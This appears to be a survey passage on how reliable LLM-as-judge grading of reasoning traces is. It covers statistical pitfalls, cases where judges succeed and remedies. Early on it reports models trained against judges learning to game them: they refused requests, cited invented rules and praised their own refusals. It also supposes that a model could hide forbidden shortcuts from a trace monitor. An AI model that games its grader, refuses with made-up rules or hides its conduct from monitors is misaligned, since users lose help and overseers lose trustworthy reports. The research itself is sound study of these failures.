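Liu, Yu and colleagues observed this with chat replies in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its marks from 0 to 9. They then trained three small chat models to get high marks from the Qwen3 judges and had gpt-oss-120b mark the results at regular intervals.

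Some of the Qwen3 judges gave a mark without reasoning first. Most chat models trained with these judges eventually got the full 9 points from them, but by the end of training their marks from gpt-oss-120b, the reference judge, had dropped sharply. During that decline, the training judge rated newer versions of a model at least as high as older ones, while the reference judge rated the newer versions lower. Larger training judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

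The usual test of a judge gave little warning of this. On ordinary replies, the 14-billion-parameter judge agreed closely with gpt-oss-120b, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88. Giving the judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised alpha to 0.90, but models trained with that judge still learned to exploit it. In terms of the two-trait model, the judge was tested on ordinary replies, and training then produced replies with a different value of *r*.

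Judges that had learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b before giving a mark seemed at first to solve the problem, because the chat models trained with them also got high marks from the reference judge. But when Liu and colleagues read 100 replies by one of these models, they found that it had learned to fool both judges. It declined the request, cited an invented rule against it and praised its own refusal. The researchers rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to guard against this, without success.

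The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares replies in pairs, this small Llama model beat the baseline about 90% of the time. That put it above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, both much stronger models. This reversal is more convincing than any in the table of negative results, because anyone who reads the replies can see that the ranking is wrong. However, the result concerns chat, and the training deliberately pushed the model towards whatever a judge would reward.

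The same thing could happen when a judge checks traces for misconduct. If the judge gives a low grade whenever a trace mentions a forbidden shortcut, a model can improve its grade by avoiding the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. If the model mostly just stops mentioning it, traces that don't mention a shortcut will become less reliable evidence of good behaviour. The model could even end up taking the shortcut more often in those traces than in the ones that openly discuss it and reject it.

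### Reversals that pooling hides

A judge can rank the traces for every problem backwards and still have a positive correlation overall. Suppose two traces for an easy problem deserve 8 and 9 points, and two for a hard problem deserve 2 and 3:

| | Easy, A | Easy, B | Hard, C | Hard, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 8 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Judge's score | 9 | 8 | 4 | 3 |

Within each problem, the judge prefers the worse trace, so rho is −1. Across all four traces, rho is 0.6, because the judge correctly rates the traces for the easy problem above those for the hard one. A developer who used the judge to choose one trace for each problem would still get the worse trace both times.

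Pooling problems can also make a judge look reversed when it ranks the traces within each problem correctly. If the judge had given the four traces 3, 4, 8 and 9 points, rho would be 1 within each problem but −0.6 overall. This could happen if flawed work on a hard problem looked more impressive to the judge than good work on an easy one.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much pooling can make a judge look more accurate than it is. The study used best-of-*n* selection, in which a system produces several answers and a judge picks one. For each of 5,000 chat prompts, GPT-5 scored four answers by Llama models on a scale from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with the dataset's reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 when pooled across prompts and 0.27 within prompts (95% interval 0.23 to 0.30).

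The pooled correlation is the sum of a part that comes from differences between prompts and a part that comes from differences within them:

*r*(pooled) = *r*(between) × √(*B*₁*B*₂) + *r*(within) × √((1 − *B*₁)(1 − *B*₂))

*B*₁ is the share of the variance in the judge's scores that lies between prompts, and *B*₂ is the same share for the reference scores. Here they were 74% and 81%, so the last square root is 0.22. The judge's ability to tell apart answers to the same prompt therefore contributed 0.27 × 0.22 ≈ 0.06 to the pooled correlation, and the other 0.41 came from recognising which prompts had better answers on average. If the judge had got the differences within each prompt exactly backwards, with a correlation of −1, the pooled correlation would still have been 0.41 − 0.22 = 0.19.

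GPT-5 did not rank backwards, but it chose the best of the four answers only 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. Its picks achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picks would have achieved.

Much of this weakness came from ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two-thirds of the comparisons between answers to the same prompt were tied. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, it either scored both answers or compared them directly. Direct comparison reduced the share of ties from 60% to 4% and raised the improvement over a random choice from 21% to 61% of the maximum. When the scores had tied but the reference preferred one answer, GPT-5 usually picked that answer in the direct comparison.

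The judges of the statistics solutions also look better in the pooled data. DeepSeek's tau for correctness was 0.275 across the solutions of all five models. Calculated for each model separately, it was 0.40, 0.29, 0.29, 0.03 and −0.05, an average of 0.19. A developer working with the original LLaMA model would have learned little about the judge from the pooled figure.

Pooling models doesn't always inflate a method's correlation with accuracy. *TRACE* (2026) scores a trace by the structure of its argument, and the scores had an overall correlation of 0.74 with benchmark accuracy. The correlation was above 0.78 within each of seven models, so differences between models can't explain the result. But each model's correlation is calculated across different benchmarks, and harder benchmarks might lower both the score and the accuracy. The result therefore doesn't establish that the method can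 pick the better of two traces for the same problem.

A similar gap appears between scores for single traces and scores averaged over several traces. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests how well models plan experiments, using the average of marks from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge's score. For single traces, the rank correlation between this score and human marks was 0.43 for designing experiments that can distinguish between hypotheses and 0.68 for predicting results. Both correlations were above 0.70 when each model's scores were averaged over three traces, which cancels some of the random error in individual marks.

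### Noise shrinks a correlation but does not reverse it

Judges' grades vary between runs, and human labels contain mistakes. It might seem that enough noise could turn a ranking around, but purely random noise can't do this on average. In the two-trait model, the noise term *s*² appears only in the denominator, so it brings the correlation closer to zero without changing its sign. If errors in the judge's grades and in the ground truth are random and independent,

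observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*₁*R*₂)

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of the judge and of the ground truth, each between 0 and 1. With a true correlation of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the expected result is 0.27. A true correlation of −0.28 would become −0.15, so noise can also hide a real reversal.

Random errors also weaken the correlation when labels only mark traces as sound or flawed. If half of the traces are sound and a random share *q* of the labels is wrong, the correlation is multiplied by 1 − 2*q*. With 20% wrong labels, it falls to 60% of its true value. It changes sign only if more than half of the labels are wrong.

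A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the human raters spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion with a colleague, and doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. Rushed ratings would add random errors to the labels and pull the models' scores towards 50%. This could help explain why most models did no better than chance, but not why a model would score below chance.

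A language model judge can make models look closer in accuracy than they are. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, judges overrate models weaker than themselves and underrate stronger ones. If a judge with a true accuracy of 70% moves every estimate a quarter of the way towards its own accuracy, models with 80% and 60% come out at 77.5% and 62.5%, still in the right order. But some judges also overrate models from their own company, which can reverse the order of two close models. For example, a 4-point bonus would put a model with 70% accuracy above one with 72%.

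The bonus can reverse the order because it consistently favours some models over others. Systematic errors in the ground truth can do just as much harm. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before they act, gives an example that involves two measures of agents' behaviour and no judge. Across what appear to be ten models, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.76. Chance alone would produce a correlation that strong only about 1% of the time. But one of the measures used a strict rule to decide whether an agent's action was equivalent to the expected one. After the researchers corrected the rates using labels from two human reviewers, the correlation was −0.24, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.04. The strict rule had apparently affected some models more than others. A significance test can't detect this kind of error because it assumes that the measurements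 mean the same thing for every model.

### Negative results by chance

Random noise can easily reverse a correlation in a small sample, though it doesn't do so on average. Five models can be ranked in 120 possible orders. If the judge's order is unrelated to the true one, all 120 are equally likely: 57 give a negative rho, 57 give a positive rho, and 6 give exactly zero. A useless judge will therefore seem to rank the models backwards nearly half the time.

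A judge with some skill can also get a negative result. If the true correlation is 0.3, the measured correlation will be negative in roughly a third of samples of five, a fifth of samples of ten and 2% of samples of 50. Noise makes this more likely by bringing the expected correlation closer to zero.

With only five models, even a strong negative correlation is weak evidence. Of the 120 possible orders, 10 give a rho of at least 0.9 in either direction, so a correlation that strong occurs by chance about 8% of the time. The only negative correlation that would be significant at the usual 5% level is a complete reversal. To reach that level with ten models, rho has to be below about −0.65, and with 50 models, below about −0.28.

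Some checks of judges are still this small. *OmniCoT* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about panoramic images, compares two judges on five models and finds that they rank the models identically on each of three measures, so rho is 1.0. Two unrelated rankings of five models would match only once in 120 times, so the agreement probably isn't due to chance. But the comparison can't show how often the judges would disagree about other, more closely matched models, and it doesn't test whether the ranking is correct.

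A study that reports many correlations will probably include a few negative ones. Of the 24 AUROC values for Li and colleagues' graders of code reasoning, seven were below 0.5. If the graders had no skill, about 12 values would be below 0.5. Seven or fewer would be that low only about 3% of the time if the values were independent, but they aren't quite independent because the graders judged the same traces. Together, the results suggest that the graders are slightly better than chance.

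## Why do judges do well on some tasks and badly on others?

Judges perform close to chance on some tests of code reasoning, while on some clinical tasks their grades have a correlation above 0.9 with experts' grades. At least four things could cause such differences: whether a judge can check the criterion by reading the text, whether it knows the subject, how much the traces differ in quality, and how well human experts agree. These often vary together, so the most useful comparisons hold some of them fixed.

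### Where judges do best

Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, report the strongest result on ranking models. Their benchmark has 820 problems written by experts, about two-thirds of them with a marking rubric. Five judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored the answers of 53 configurations, nearly all of them a model set to a particular amount of thinking. The rank correlation between two judges averaged 0.996. By Spearman's formula, this means a configuration typically moves by only one or two places when the judge changes. The judges' leniency differed by up to 8.2 percentage points, but this hardly affected the order.

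The 0.996 measures agreement among judges. A developer could replace one judge with another and get nearly the same ranking, but all five could still share the same mistakes. The judges also used the same rubrics, and the team had rewritten criteria that judges were consistently unsure about, which probably raised agreement. But experts wrote and reviewed the criteria, so the judges were at least applying a human standard.

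In the healthcare studies, the median correlation of 0.69 is with human experts, so it is evidence that the judges agree with an outside standard. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* also reports a median raw agreement with experts of 83% across 13 studies and a median kappa of 0.78 across 10.

A language model also did well at grading AI agents that settle moderation and refund cases by searching websites for hidden evidence. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 to score the agents' stated reasoning from 0 to 1. On 100 cases, its scores correlated at 0.92 with human scores.

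Judges are also very good at checking final answers against a key. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten models 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, together with the correct answers. On average, the models judged 96.5% of the answers correctly.

This last standard is only partly independent of the judges. The researchers tried 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, and counted a verdict as correct if at least 90% of the combinations gave it. They resolved only the remaining 47 of the 600 items by hand. An accuracy of 96.5% means about 21 errors per combination. None can be on the 429 unanimous items, and at most 12.4 on average can be on the 124 nearly unanimous ones. That leaves at least 8.6 errors on the 47 disputed items, an error rate of at least 18%.

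### Criteria that a reader can check

The GIM rubrics break an answer into small claims that a judge can verify without a reference answer. For example, "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters" is an acceptable criterion, but "Calculates the length of side AB" is not. Including the length means the judge only has to look for that number instead of doing the geometry itself.

The healthcare studies mostly fit this explanation. Judges checking 13,290 factual statements in hospital summaries agreed with experts 89% of the time, compared with 73% on counselling replies. But the highest correlation in the review, 0.94, was for one dimension of psychosocial safety, which sounds about as subjective as counselling. The studies also used different judges, experts and scales.

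*Beyond Accuracy* allows a closer comparison because the same judges and the same two experts marked the same 60 traces on two criteria. In these traces, agents plan experiments to find out which of 20 mechanisms drives a chemical reaction. A trace gets full marks for predictive reasoning if it describes how the result would differ between mechanisms, and for experiment design if the proposed experiment directly tests the difference the trace identified. The table shows the rank correlations.

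| Criterion | Expert and expert | Judge and expert 1 | Judge and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive reasoning | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Experiment design | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

The judge did worse on experiment design than on predictions, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap could be due to chance. Disagreement between the experts doesn't explain the gap, because they agreed on experiment design at least as much as on predictions. A more likely reason is that a judge can read a prediction directly in the text, but has to work out what an experiment would reveal.

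A criterion that is easy to check may also be easy to satisfy without doing the task any better. When the researchers told the agents to work through the reasoning steps explicitly, the average score for predictive reasoning rose for all nine models tested. The changes in their accuracy in identifying the mechanism ranged from −5.5 to +4.5 percentage points, and none was clearly different from zero.

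Which judge is best also depends on the criterion. In *C²-Faith*, the ranking of the judges changed between detecting that a step had been altered and identifying which one.

### Knowing the subject

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) compared two small judges that run on a local computer. A very small GPT-2 model wrote 300 responses to 100 questions, and nine people and both judges scored each response from 0 to 100. The table shows each judge's correlation with the average human score.

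| Category | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Instruction following | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Writing | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Both judges graded the same 60 mathematics responses, and Tiwari compared their scores with the same human scores, so the gap between 0.03 and 0.51 has to come from the judges. If the 60 responses were independent, the 95% intervals would be −0.23 to 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.29 to 0.67 for Qwen. The true intervals are probably wider, because each question has three responses.

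LLaMA's scores in mathematics were 36 points away from the human ones on average, compared with 17 for Qwen. This may be because Qwen is better at mathematics, but Tiwari didn't test whether the judges could solve the problems. LLaMA also scored responses 23 points too high across all categories, so it probably gave high marks to many wrong answers. However, it did better than Qwen at judging instruction following.

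Comparing categories is harder than comparing judges. Both judges had correlations near zero for reasoning, but this could be because GPT-2's responses were all about equally bad. Half of the responses were no longer than 77 characters, so those can't have contained much reasoning.

Specialist knowledge probably mattered when GPT-4o marked a Polish law exam. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three models take the qualifying exam for the chamber that settles disputes over public contracts. Part of the exam was to write a legal judgment. The official committee marked the results, and GPT-4o also marked them using eight criteria taken from the committee's documents. None of the models passed the written part, and GPT-4o's marks often diverged from the committee's.

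The rubric gave GPT-4o little reason to reward good writing, since it assigned 60 of the 100 points to the use of legal provisions and the analysis of the facts, and only 10 to language, clarity and general style. The models' weaknesses included incorrect citations of the law, which an examiner who doesn't know Polish procurement law can miss. However, GPT-4o is now an old model, and three candidates are too few to measure how well two examiners agree. The exam is a good example of a judge failing, but it doesn't justify the general claim in the paper's title.

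Researchers can also give the judge the knowledge it needs. In the web-agent study, DeepSeek received the facts the agent should have found, the correct verdict and a model explanation. The answer checkers had the correct answer to each question, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that lowering the checkers' reasoning effort didn't make them less accurate. But a judge that has the correct answer only has to compare it with the answer being graded, not check the reasoning.

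### When the traces hardly differ

Even a good judge will have a low correlation with experts if there is little difference in quality for it to detect. Suppose a judge's marks have a correlation of *r* with true quality in a varied sample. In another sample, the standard deviation of true quality is only a fraction *u* as large, while the judge's errors stay the same size. The correlation then becomes

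*r*′ = *ru*/√(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

With *r* = 0.7 and *u* = 0.3, it falls to 0.28, although the judge is exactly as accurate as before.

A judge's marks can be close to a person's but correlate weakly with them when the scale is saturated, meaning that nearly all the marks are at one end. The chemistry study's belief update criterion measures whether the trace's list of plausible mechanisms matches the latest data. Nearly all the agents did this well. Over 30 traces, the rank correlation between the judge's marks and one author's was 0.28, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.65, but their marks differed by only 0.25 points on average on a scale from 0 to 2. For predictive reasoning, the average difference was larger, at 0.30 points, yet the correlation was 0.68.

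*Beyond Accuracy* therefore treats the rank correlations on its saturated scales as uninformative and relies instead on the size of the differences between the judge's marks and the author's. Small differences don't prove much either, because a judge that gave every trace a 2 would also be close to the author's marks. The researchers would need more traces with poor belief updates to find out whether the judge can recognise them. The high marks in the study of the European Court of Human Rights caused the same problem.

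The web-agent study shows how a judge can do well in validation and still have trouble ranking models. Sakib and colleagues balanced successes against failures in the sample of 100 cases and included easy, medium and hard tasks, so the reasoning probably varied a lot in quality. The eight models' average reasoning scores were much closer together, ranging from 30.5% to 42.9% on the Wikipedia tasks, with a standard deviation of about 5 points.

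Suppose a second judge graded the same traces, and the differences between the two judges' marks for single traces had a standard deviation of 20 points. With 35 tasks per model, the differences between the judges' averages for each model would have a standard deviation of 20/√35 ≈ 3.4 points. The two sets of averages would then correlate at only about 0.77, even if neither judge favoured any model.

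GIM's ranking is more stable because its models differ more and each model's score uses far more data. The abilities in the published ranking span about 3 units on a log-odds scale, and most have a 95% interval of ±0.05. Two judges' individual scores correlated at 0.92, while their rankings of the models, which average over hundreds of problems, correlated at 0.996.

### How far human disagreement limits the score

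If experts disagree about which traces are good, no judge can agree with all the experts. Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialChain*, measured such disagreement with 198 answers to questions such as whether there are kittens to the right of the bread in a picture. Two people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored every answer and its reasoning. In the study, "faithfulness" means that the reasoning matches the objects and positions in the picture, not that it shows how the model reached its answer.

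The table gives the rank correlations. The last column applies the square-root rule from classical test theory, which assumes that people's errors are random and independent.

| Criterion | Two people | Judge and one person | Perfect judge and one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correctness | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Faithfulness | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Completeness | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Sousa and colleagues treat the agreement between two people as the ceiling and conclude that their judge has reached it. The true ceiling is higher, because both people make errors and a perfect judge would not. Their judge reached 73% of this higher ceiling for faithfulness, 80% for correctness and 85% for completeness. Correctness has the highest raw figure, but much of its lead over completeness comes from people agreeing more about correctness.

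Some of the disagreement followed a pattern. The people looked at the picture, while the judge worked from a written list of the objects and their relations. In 56 cases the judge gave a low faithfulness score and the people gave a high one. These traces mentioned an average of 7.7 spatial relations, compared with 10.4 in the traces the judge scored highly. People who could see that the conclusion was right found such traces reasonable, while the judge marked them down for leaving out relations.

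Averaging ratings from more people raises the highest agreement a judge can reach with them. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had judges rate how toxic a sentence was, and collected 15 human ratings per sentence. Krippendorff's alpha between the raters was only 0.68, but by the formula for averaged ratings, the average of 15 has a reliability of about 0.97. The judges' agreement with that average was 0.91 to 0.94, depending on the prompt. In the study of local judges, the average correlation between any two of the nine people's ratings was 0.97, so human disagreement can't explain the judges' weak overall results there.

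A judge's measured agreement with experts also depends on how researchers combine the experts' opinions. One judge in the healthcare review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert is a lenient test. A judge that matched each of three experts 45% of the time would match at least one 83% of the time, if the matches were independent.

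### What the prompt and the scale change

Vaugrante and Hagendorff combined their ten models with three prompts and four scales to measure how the grading setup affects ratings. Each of the 120 resulting judges rated the sentiment and toxicity of more than 500 sentences. Converted to a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was typically within 0.11 points of the human average.

Changing only the scale could shift the average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of this shift came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which the judges rated sentences as too toxic. The researchers suspect that judges read 0 as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint. Among the other scales, the choice of scale changed toxicity ratings by only 0.07 points on average, about the same as for sentiment (0.06).

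The researchers conclude that design matters more for subjective tasks, since people agreed less about toxicity than about sentiment. But two rating tasks are weak evidence for a general rule. A scale centred on zero also suits sentiment much better than toxicity, because sentiment can be negative or positive.

When the judges checked answers, the prompt barely changed their accuracy and mainly affected what kind of errors they made. Wrong answers that a judge had accepted made up 81% of the errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest. Two setups with the same accuracy can therefore be wrong in opposite directions, and one of them would make every model look better than it is.

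No model was consistently the best judge. GLM-5.3 came first in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale for toxicity, but ninth in two others. If a study compares judges with a single prompt and scale, the model that comes first may therefore rank lower with a different combination.

Changing the judge can also change a study's main figures without changing the ranking much. Sousa and colleagues calculated a "shortcut rate", the share of correct answers whose reasoning the judge scored 0.5 or lower for faithfulness. When they replaced Claude with GPT-5.6 as the judge, the two judges' rankings of nine models had a rank correlation of 0.88, but the shortcut rate for Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 26% to 59%.

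## What makes grades of reasoning more reliable?

Changing the prompt, grading scale or model can shift a judge's grades without making them more accurate. Other remedies are meant to improve accuracy. The simplest get more information out of the judge's impression of a trace, while the most demanding replace that impression with a test that doesn't depend on how the trace reads.

### Using more than the most likely mark

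A judge that gives a trace a 4 usually also assigns some probability to a 3 and a 5. The standard method keeps only the most likely mark, called the mode. The alternative is to take the mean of all the marks, weighted by their probabilities:

score = Σ *k* × *P*(*k*)

Suppose a judge's probabilities for marks of 3, 4 and 5 are 10%, 50% and 40% for trace A, and 40%, 50% and 10% for trace B. The most likely mark is 4 for both traces, but the mean mark is 4.3 for A and 3.7 for B.

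*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on pairs of replies in which people had marked one as better. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored single replies from 1 to 9 without first writing an explanation, using the mean raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%. On the reasoning questions alone, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 80.3% to 88.0% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 64.8% to 81.9%.

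Nearly all of GPT-4o's overall gain came from breaking ties. Its modes tied on 17% of the pairs, and a tie counted as half right. The means picked the better reply in 72% of these ties, which adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 of the 4.0 points. Pairwise grading also avoids most ties. Even without the mean, GPT-4o was right 89.7% of the time when it compared the replies directly.

The mean can't correct a mistake the judge is sure of. Finer scores can also be unstable when the traces hardly differ, as in Zhu and Zhang's audit.

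### Reasoning before the grade

Asking a judge to reason first lets it check the trace, but may also commit it to its first idea. When GPT-4o wrote a brief explanation before its mark, the standard deviation of its probabilities over the marks fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues found that judges that scored replies with the mean did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. However, when the small judge Prometheus 2 chose between replies on MT-Bench, its accuracy was 75% with an explanation and 33% without. These are all older models without the long built-in reasoning of today's models.

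*Rethinking LLM Judges* studied this question using human-graded solutions to competition mathematics problems. Letting the judge reason freely often made its grades less consistent and had no significant effect on their agreement with human grades. Prompts that prescribed a structure for the reasoning often improved agreement. The most dependable method was having the judge compare the solution with a reference answer in a single pass, which ranked among the top three methods for all five models and first for three. More elaborate procedures, such as debates, did worse. However, a reference answer may not help a judge spot a bad argument for a right answer, as in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues.

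*Mixture of Graders* compared 13 strategies and found that the best one for a given problem differed from the best overall default in 76% of cases. This may be mostly noise rather than evidence for choosing a strategy for each problem. If the 13 strategies were equally good and their errors were random, the best one would differ from any fixed choice about 92% of the time (12/13). Only a test on new problems can show whether choosing a strategy for each one helps.

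### Asking narrower questions

A judge can answer a series of specific questions instead of giving one overall mark. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) took its questions from about 24,000 Korean court judgments. A language model turned each judgment into a tree of legal issues, with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion on each. For instance, if an insurance policy covers accidental death, the court may have to decide whether the accident was sudden, whether it was fortuitous and whether its cause was external.

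The resulting dataset is called LEGIT. A model predicts the court's decision from the facts, and for each issue the judge model checks whether the trace mentions it and reaches the court's conclusion. A correct final decision earns 5 points. With *N* issues below the top of the tree, each issue the trace mentions earns 2/*N* points, plus 3/*N* if its conclusion matches the court's. A trace with the correct decision that mentions four of five issues and gets three right scores 5 + 4 × 2/5 + 3 × 3/5 = 8.4 out of 10.

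Two groups of lawyers graded 44 traces this way, and their scores agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha 0.87). Agreement with the lawyers was 0.62 to 0.74 for the GPT and Gemini judges, but only 0.20 for the small Gemma 3 4B. The model judges were mostly too lenient, because they accepted legal concepts that only resembled the right one.

Half of the points depend on the final decision, which is easy to check, so the high alpha may be weak evidence that the lawyers agree on the individual issues. Suppose half of the traces get the decision right and the lawyers always agree on that part. Even if their scores for the issues were unrelated, with a standard deviation of 1 point, alpha would still be about 0.86.

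Lee and colleagues also gave the judges the full court judgment and asked for a single mark from 0 to 10. Every pair of judges agreed more when they used the separate issues. The lawyers didn't grade with the single mark, so it is unclear whether the separate issues also made the judges more accurate. In grading tests by RAND, a US research organisation, splitting a rubric into separate criteria was consistently less accurate than simpler approaches. These results can both hold if narrow questions increase agreement between judges without making their grades more accurate.

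Writing the questions also takes work. For mathematics, *RefGrader* derives a rubric for each problem from reference solutions, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, grading in one step, reliably flagged wrong solutions but struggled to award partial credit.

### How well judges answer narrow questions

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this step separately in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, each with a long output, one yes/no criterion and a human label. The outputs are research reports, which average about 7,000 tokens, and logs of coding agents' work, which average about 49,000.

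On the reports, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, while human annotators scored 94.5% against the final labels. On the coding logs, the best judge, GPT-5.4, had 89.4%, and the annotators scored 90.5%. The best judges were therefore about as accurate as people. But the researchers had removed ambiguous criteria, about 6% of the total, and a developer's own rubric may contain more. Accuracy also varied with the type of question. On the reports, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% on format and 86.4% on logic.

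Small error rates compound when a trace must meet every criterion. If a judge is right on each of ten criteria 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all ten right for only about 35% of traces. A score that adds up points is less sensitive to single mistakes.

Some of the errors are avoidable. All the judges became less accurate on the coding logs, often by more than 10 points, when they checked four or five criteria in one call. Taking the majority of three to five votes from the same judge helped, but further votes added little. A stricter prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on the coding logs by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, so a prompt that improves one judge may make another worse.

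### Rewarding judges for the right reasons

A judge can pick the better answer for a bad reason. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for advertisements with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the reply that people preferred. o3 noticed that the other reply exceeded the limit and that it left out the product's name, while o3-mini praised the chosen reply's emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters".

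The researchers measured such differences with a score called Rationale Consistency, which is the share of the human's reasons that the judge also gives. To compute it, they split the human explanation into separate reasons, and another language model matched each one to at most one of the judge's reasons. In the example, o3 matched three of the four human reasons and o3-mini matched none. The best models averaged only about 0.4.

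They then trained two Qwen3 judges with the reward

reward = (reasons score) × (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong)

The reasons score is higher when matching reasons come early in the judge's list. If people gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/4 ≈ 0.42. If only its fourth and fifth match, the score is (1/4 + 2/5)/4 ≈ 0.16. If the judge's verdict is wrong, the score is zero, however good its reasons are.

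With the combined reward, the larger judge was right 82.0% of the time on JudgeBench, compared with 75.7% after training on verdicts alone. The smaller judge was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 70.0%. Training the larger judge on verdicts alone lowered its Rationale Consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while the combined reward raised it to 0.37. On creative writing, which was new to the judge, the combined reward raised it only from 0.24 to 0.25.

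The method requires human explanations, and a judge gets no credit for a valid reason that the annotators missed. Giving the right reasons also doesn't prove that the judge used them to reach its verdict. When training rewarded only the reasons, the model learned to give verdicts that contradicted them.

### Looking up the facts

A judge that doesn't check claims against outside evidence can't catch an error that it would also make. Li and colleagues designed their code evaluator, VERA, after finding that many graders of code reasoning accepted plausible claims without checking them.

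VERA works in two stages. First, GPT-4o-mini gives the reasoning a mark *r* from 1 to 10, and it can search the web when a claim needs checking, for instance what a library function does. VERA converts the mark to a base score:

*p* = (*r* − 1)/9

In the second stage, the model estimates from 0 to 1 how ambiguous the task is (*a*) and how well the reasoning deals with the ambiguity (*h*). If *a* is at least 0.4, VERA adds a penalty, which is zero or negative:

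penalty = *a* × min(2*h* − 1, 0)

The final score is *p* plus the penalty, but never below 0. Suppose a trace gets an 8, so *p* is 0.78. If the task is quite ambiguous (*a* = 0.8) and the trace silently guesses what the user wants (*h* = 0.2), the penalty is 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.48 and the final score is 0.30. If *h* is 0.5 or more, there is no penalty, but handling the ambiguity well never raises the score above *p*.

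The table shows the AUROC on four datasets with parts of VERA removed. The plain judge also uses GPT-4o-mini.

| Dataset | Plain judge | VERA without search | VERA without penalty | Full VERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoderEval-RE (writing code) | 0.543 | 0.647 | 0.661 | 0.691 |
| SWEbench-RE (writing code) | 0.511 | 0.481 | 0.629 | 0.640 |
| ClassEval-RE (summarising code) | 0.496 | 0.631 | 0.707 | 0.709 |
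| DebugBench-RE (finding bugs) | 0.527 | 0.672 | 0.709 | 0.718 |

Much of VERA's improvement over the plain judge probably comes from its more specific prompt and rubric, although Li and colleagues call search the main source. On three of the four datasets, VERA without search already beats the plain judge by 0.10 to 0.15, and search adds only 0.04 to 0.08. Search does matter more than the penalty, which adds little, and without search VERA falls to chance on the fourth dataset, SWEbench-RE. But that result is uncertain because SWEbench-RE has only 21 sound traces and 90 flawed ones, so an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.07.

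VERA still gives a flawed trace a higher score than a sound one in about three out of ten comparisons. Its designers also got their ideas from errors on the benchmark they later used to test it, so it may do worse on new data.

### Testing whether a solution helps

For research-level mathematics, there may be no answer key and nothing to look up. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, test a solution by its consequences. They show a model the original problem with a proposed solution, then ask it to solve a related problem whose answer they know. The solution's score is the share of attempts that succeed:

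*U* = (correct attempts on related problems)/(all attempts)

If the proposed solution uses the right method, the model should be able to reuse it on a related problem. In one example, the problem was to count certain subsets of a symmetry group, and a wrong solution mistakenly counted another kind of object instead. A model that copied this method would also get the wrong answer to the related problem, which was about a different group.

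Mathematicians wrote 70 problems, each with a reference solution and up to two related problems. For every problem, the researchers collected four right and five wrong solutions written by language models and checked the reasoning by hand. They then ranked the solutions in two ways, by their consequences and by an ordinary judge's marks, using the same models and 64 runs per solution for both. Each table cell gives the judge's result first and the consequence-based result second.

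| Model | Top-ranked solution is right | AUROC | Expert's solution beats the average wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72% → 75% | 0.69 → 0.79 | 53% → 74% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67% → 76% | 0.71 → 0.80 | 49% → 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61% → 76% | 0.66 → 0.76 | 47% → 86% |
| Qwen3-235B | 63% → 73% | 0.69 → 0.71 | 67% → 81% |

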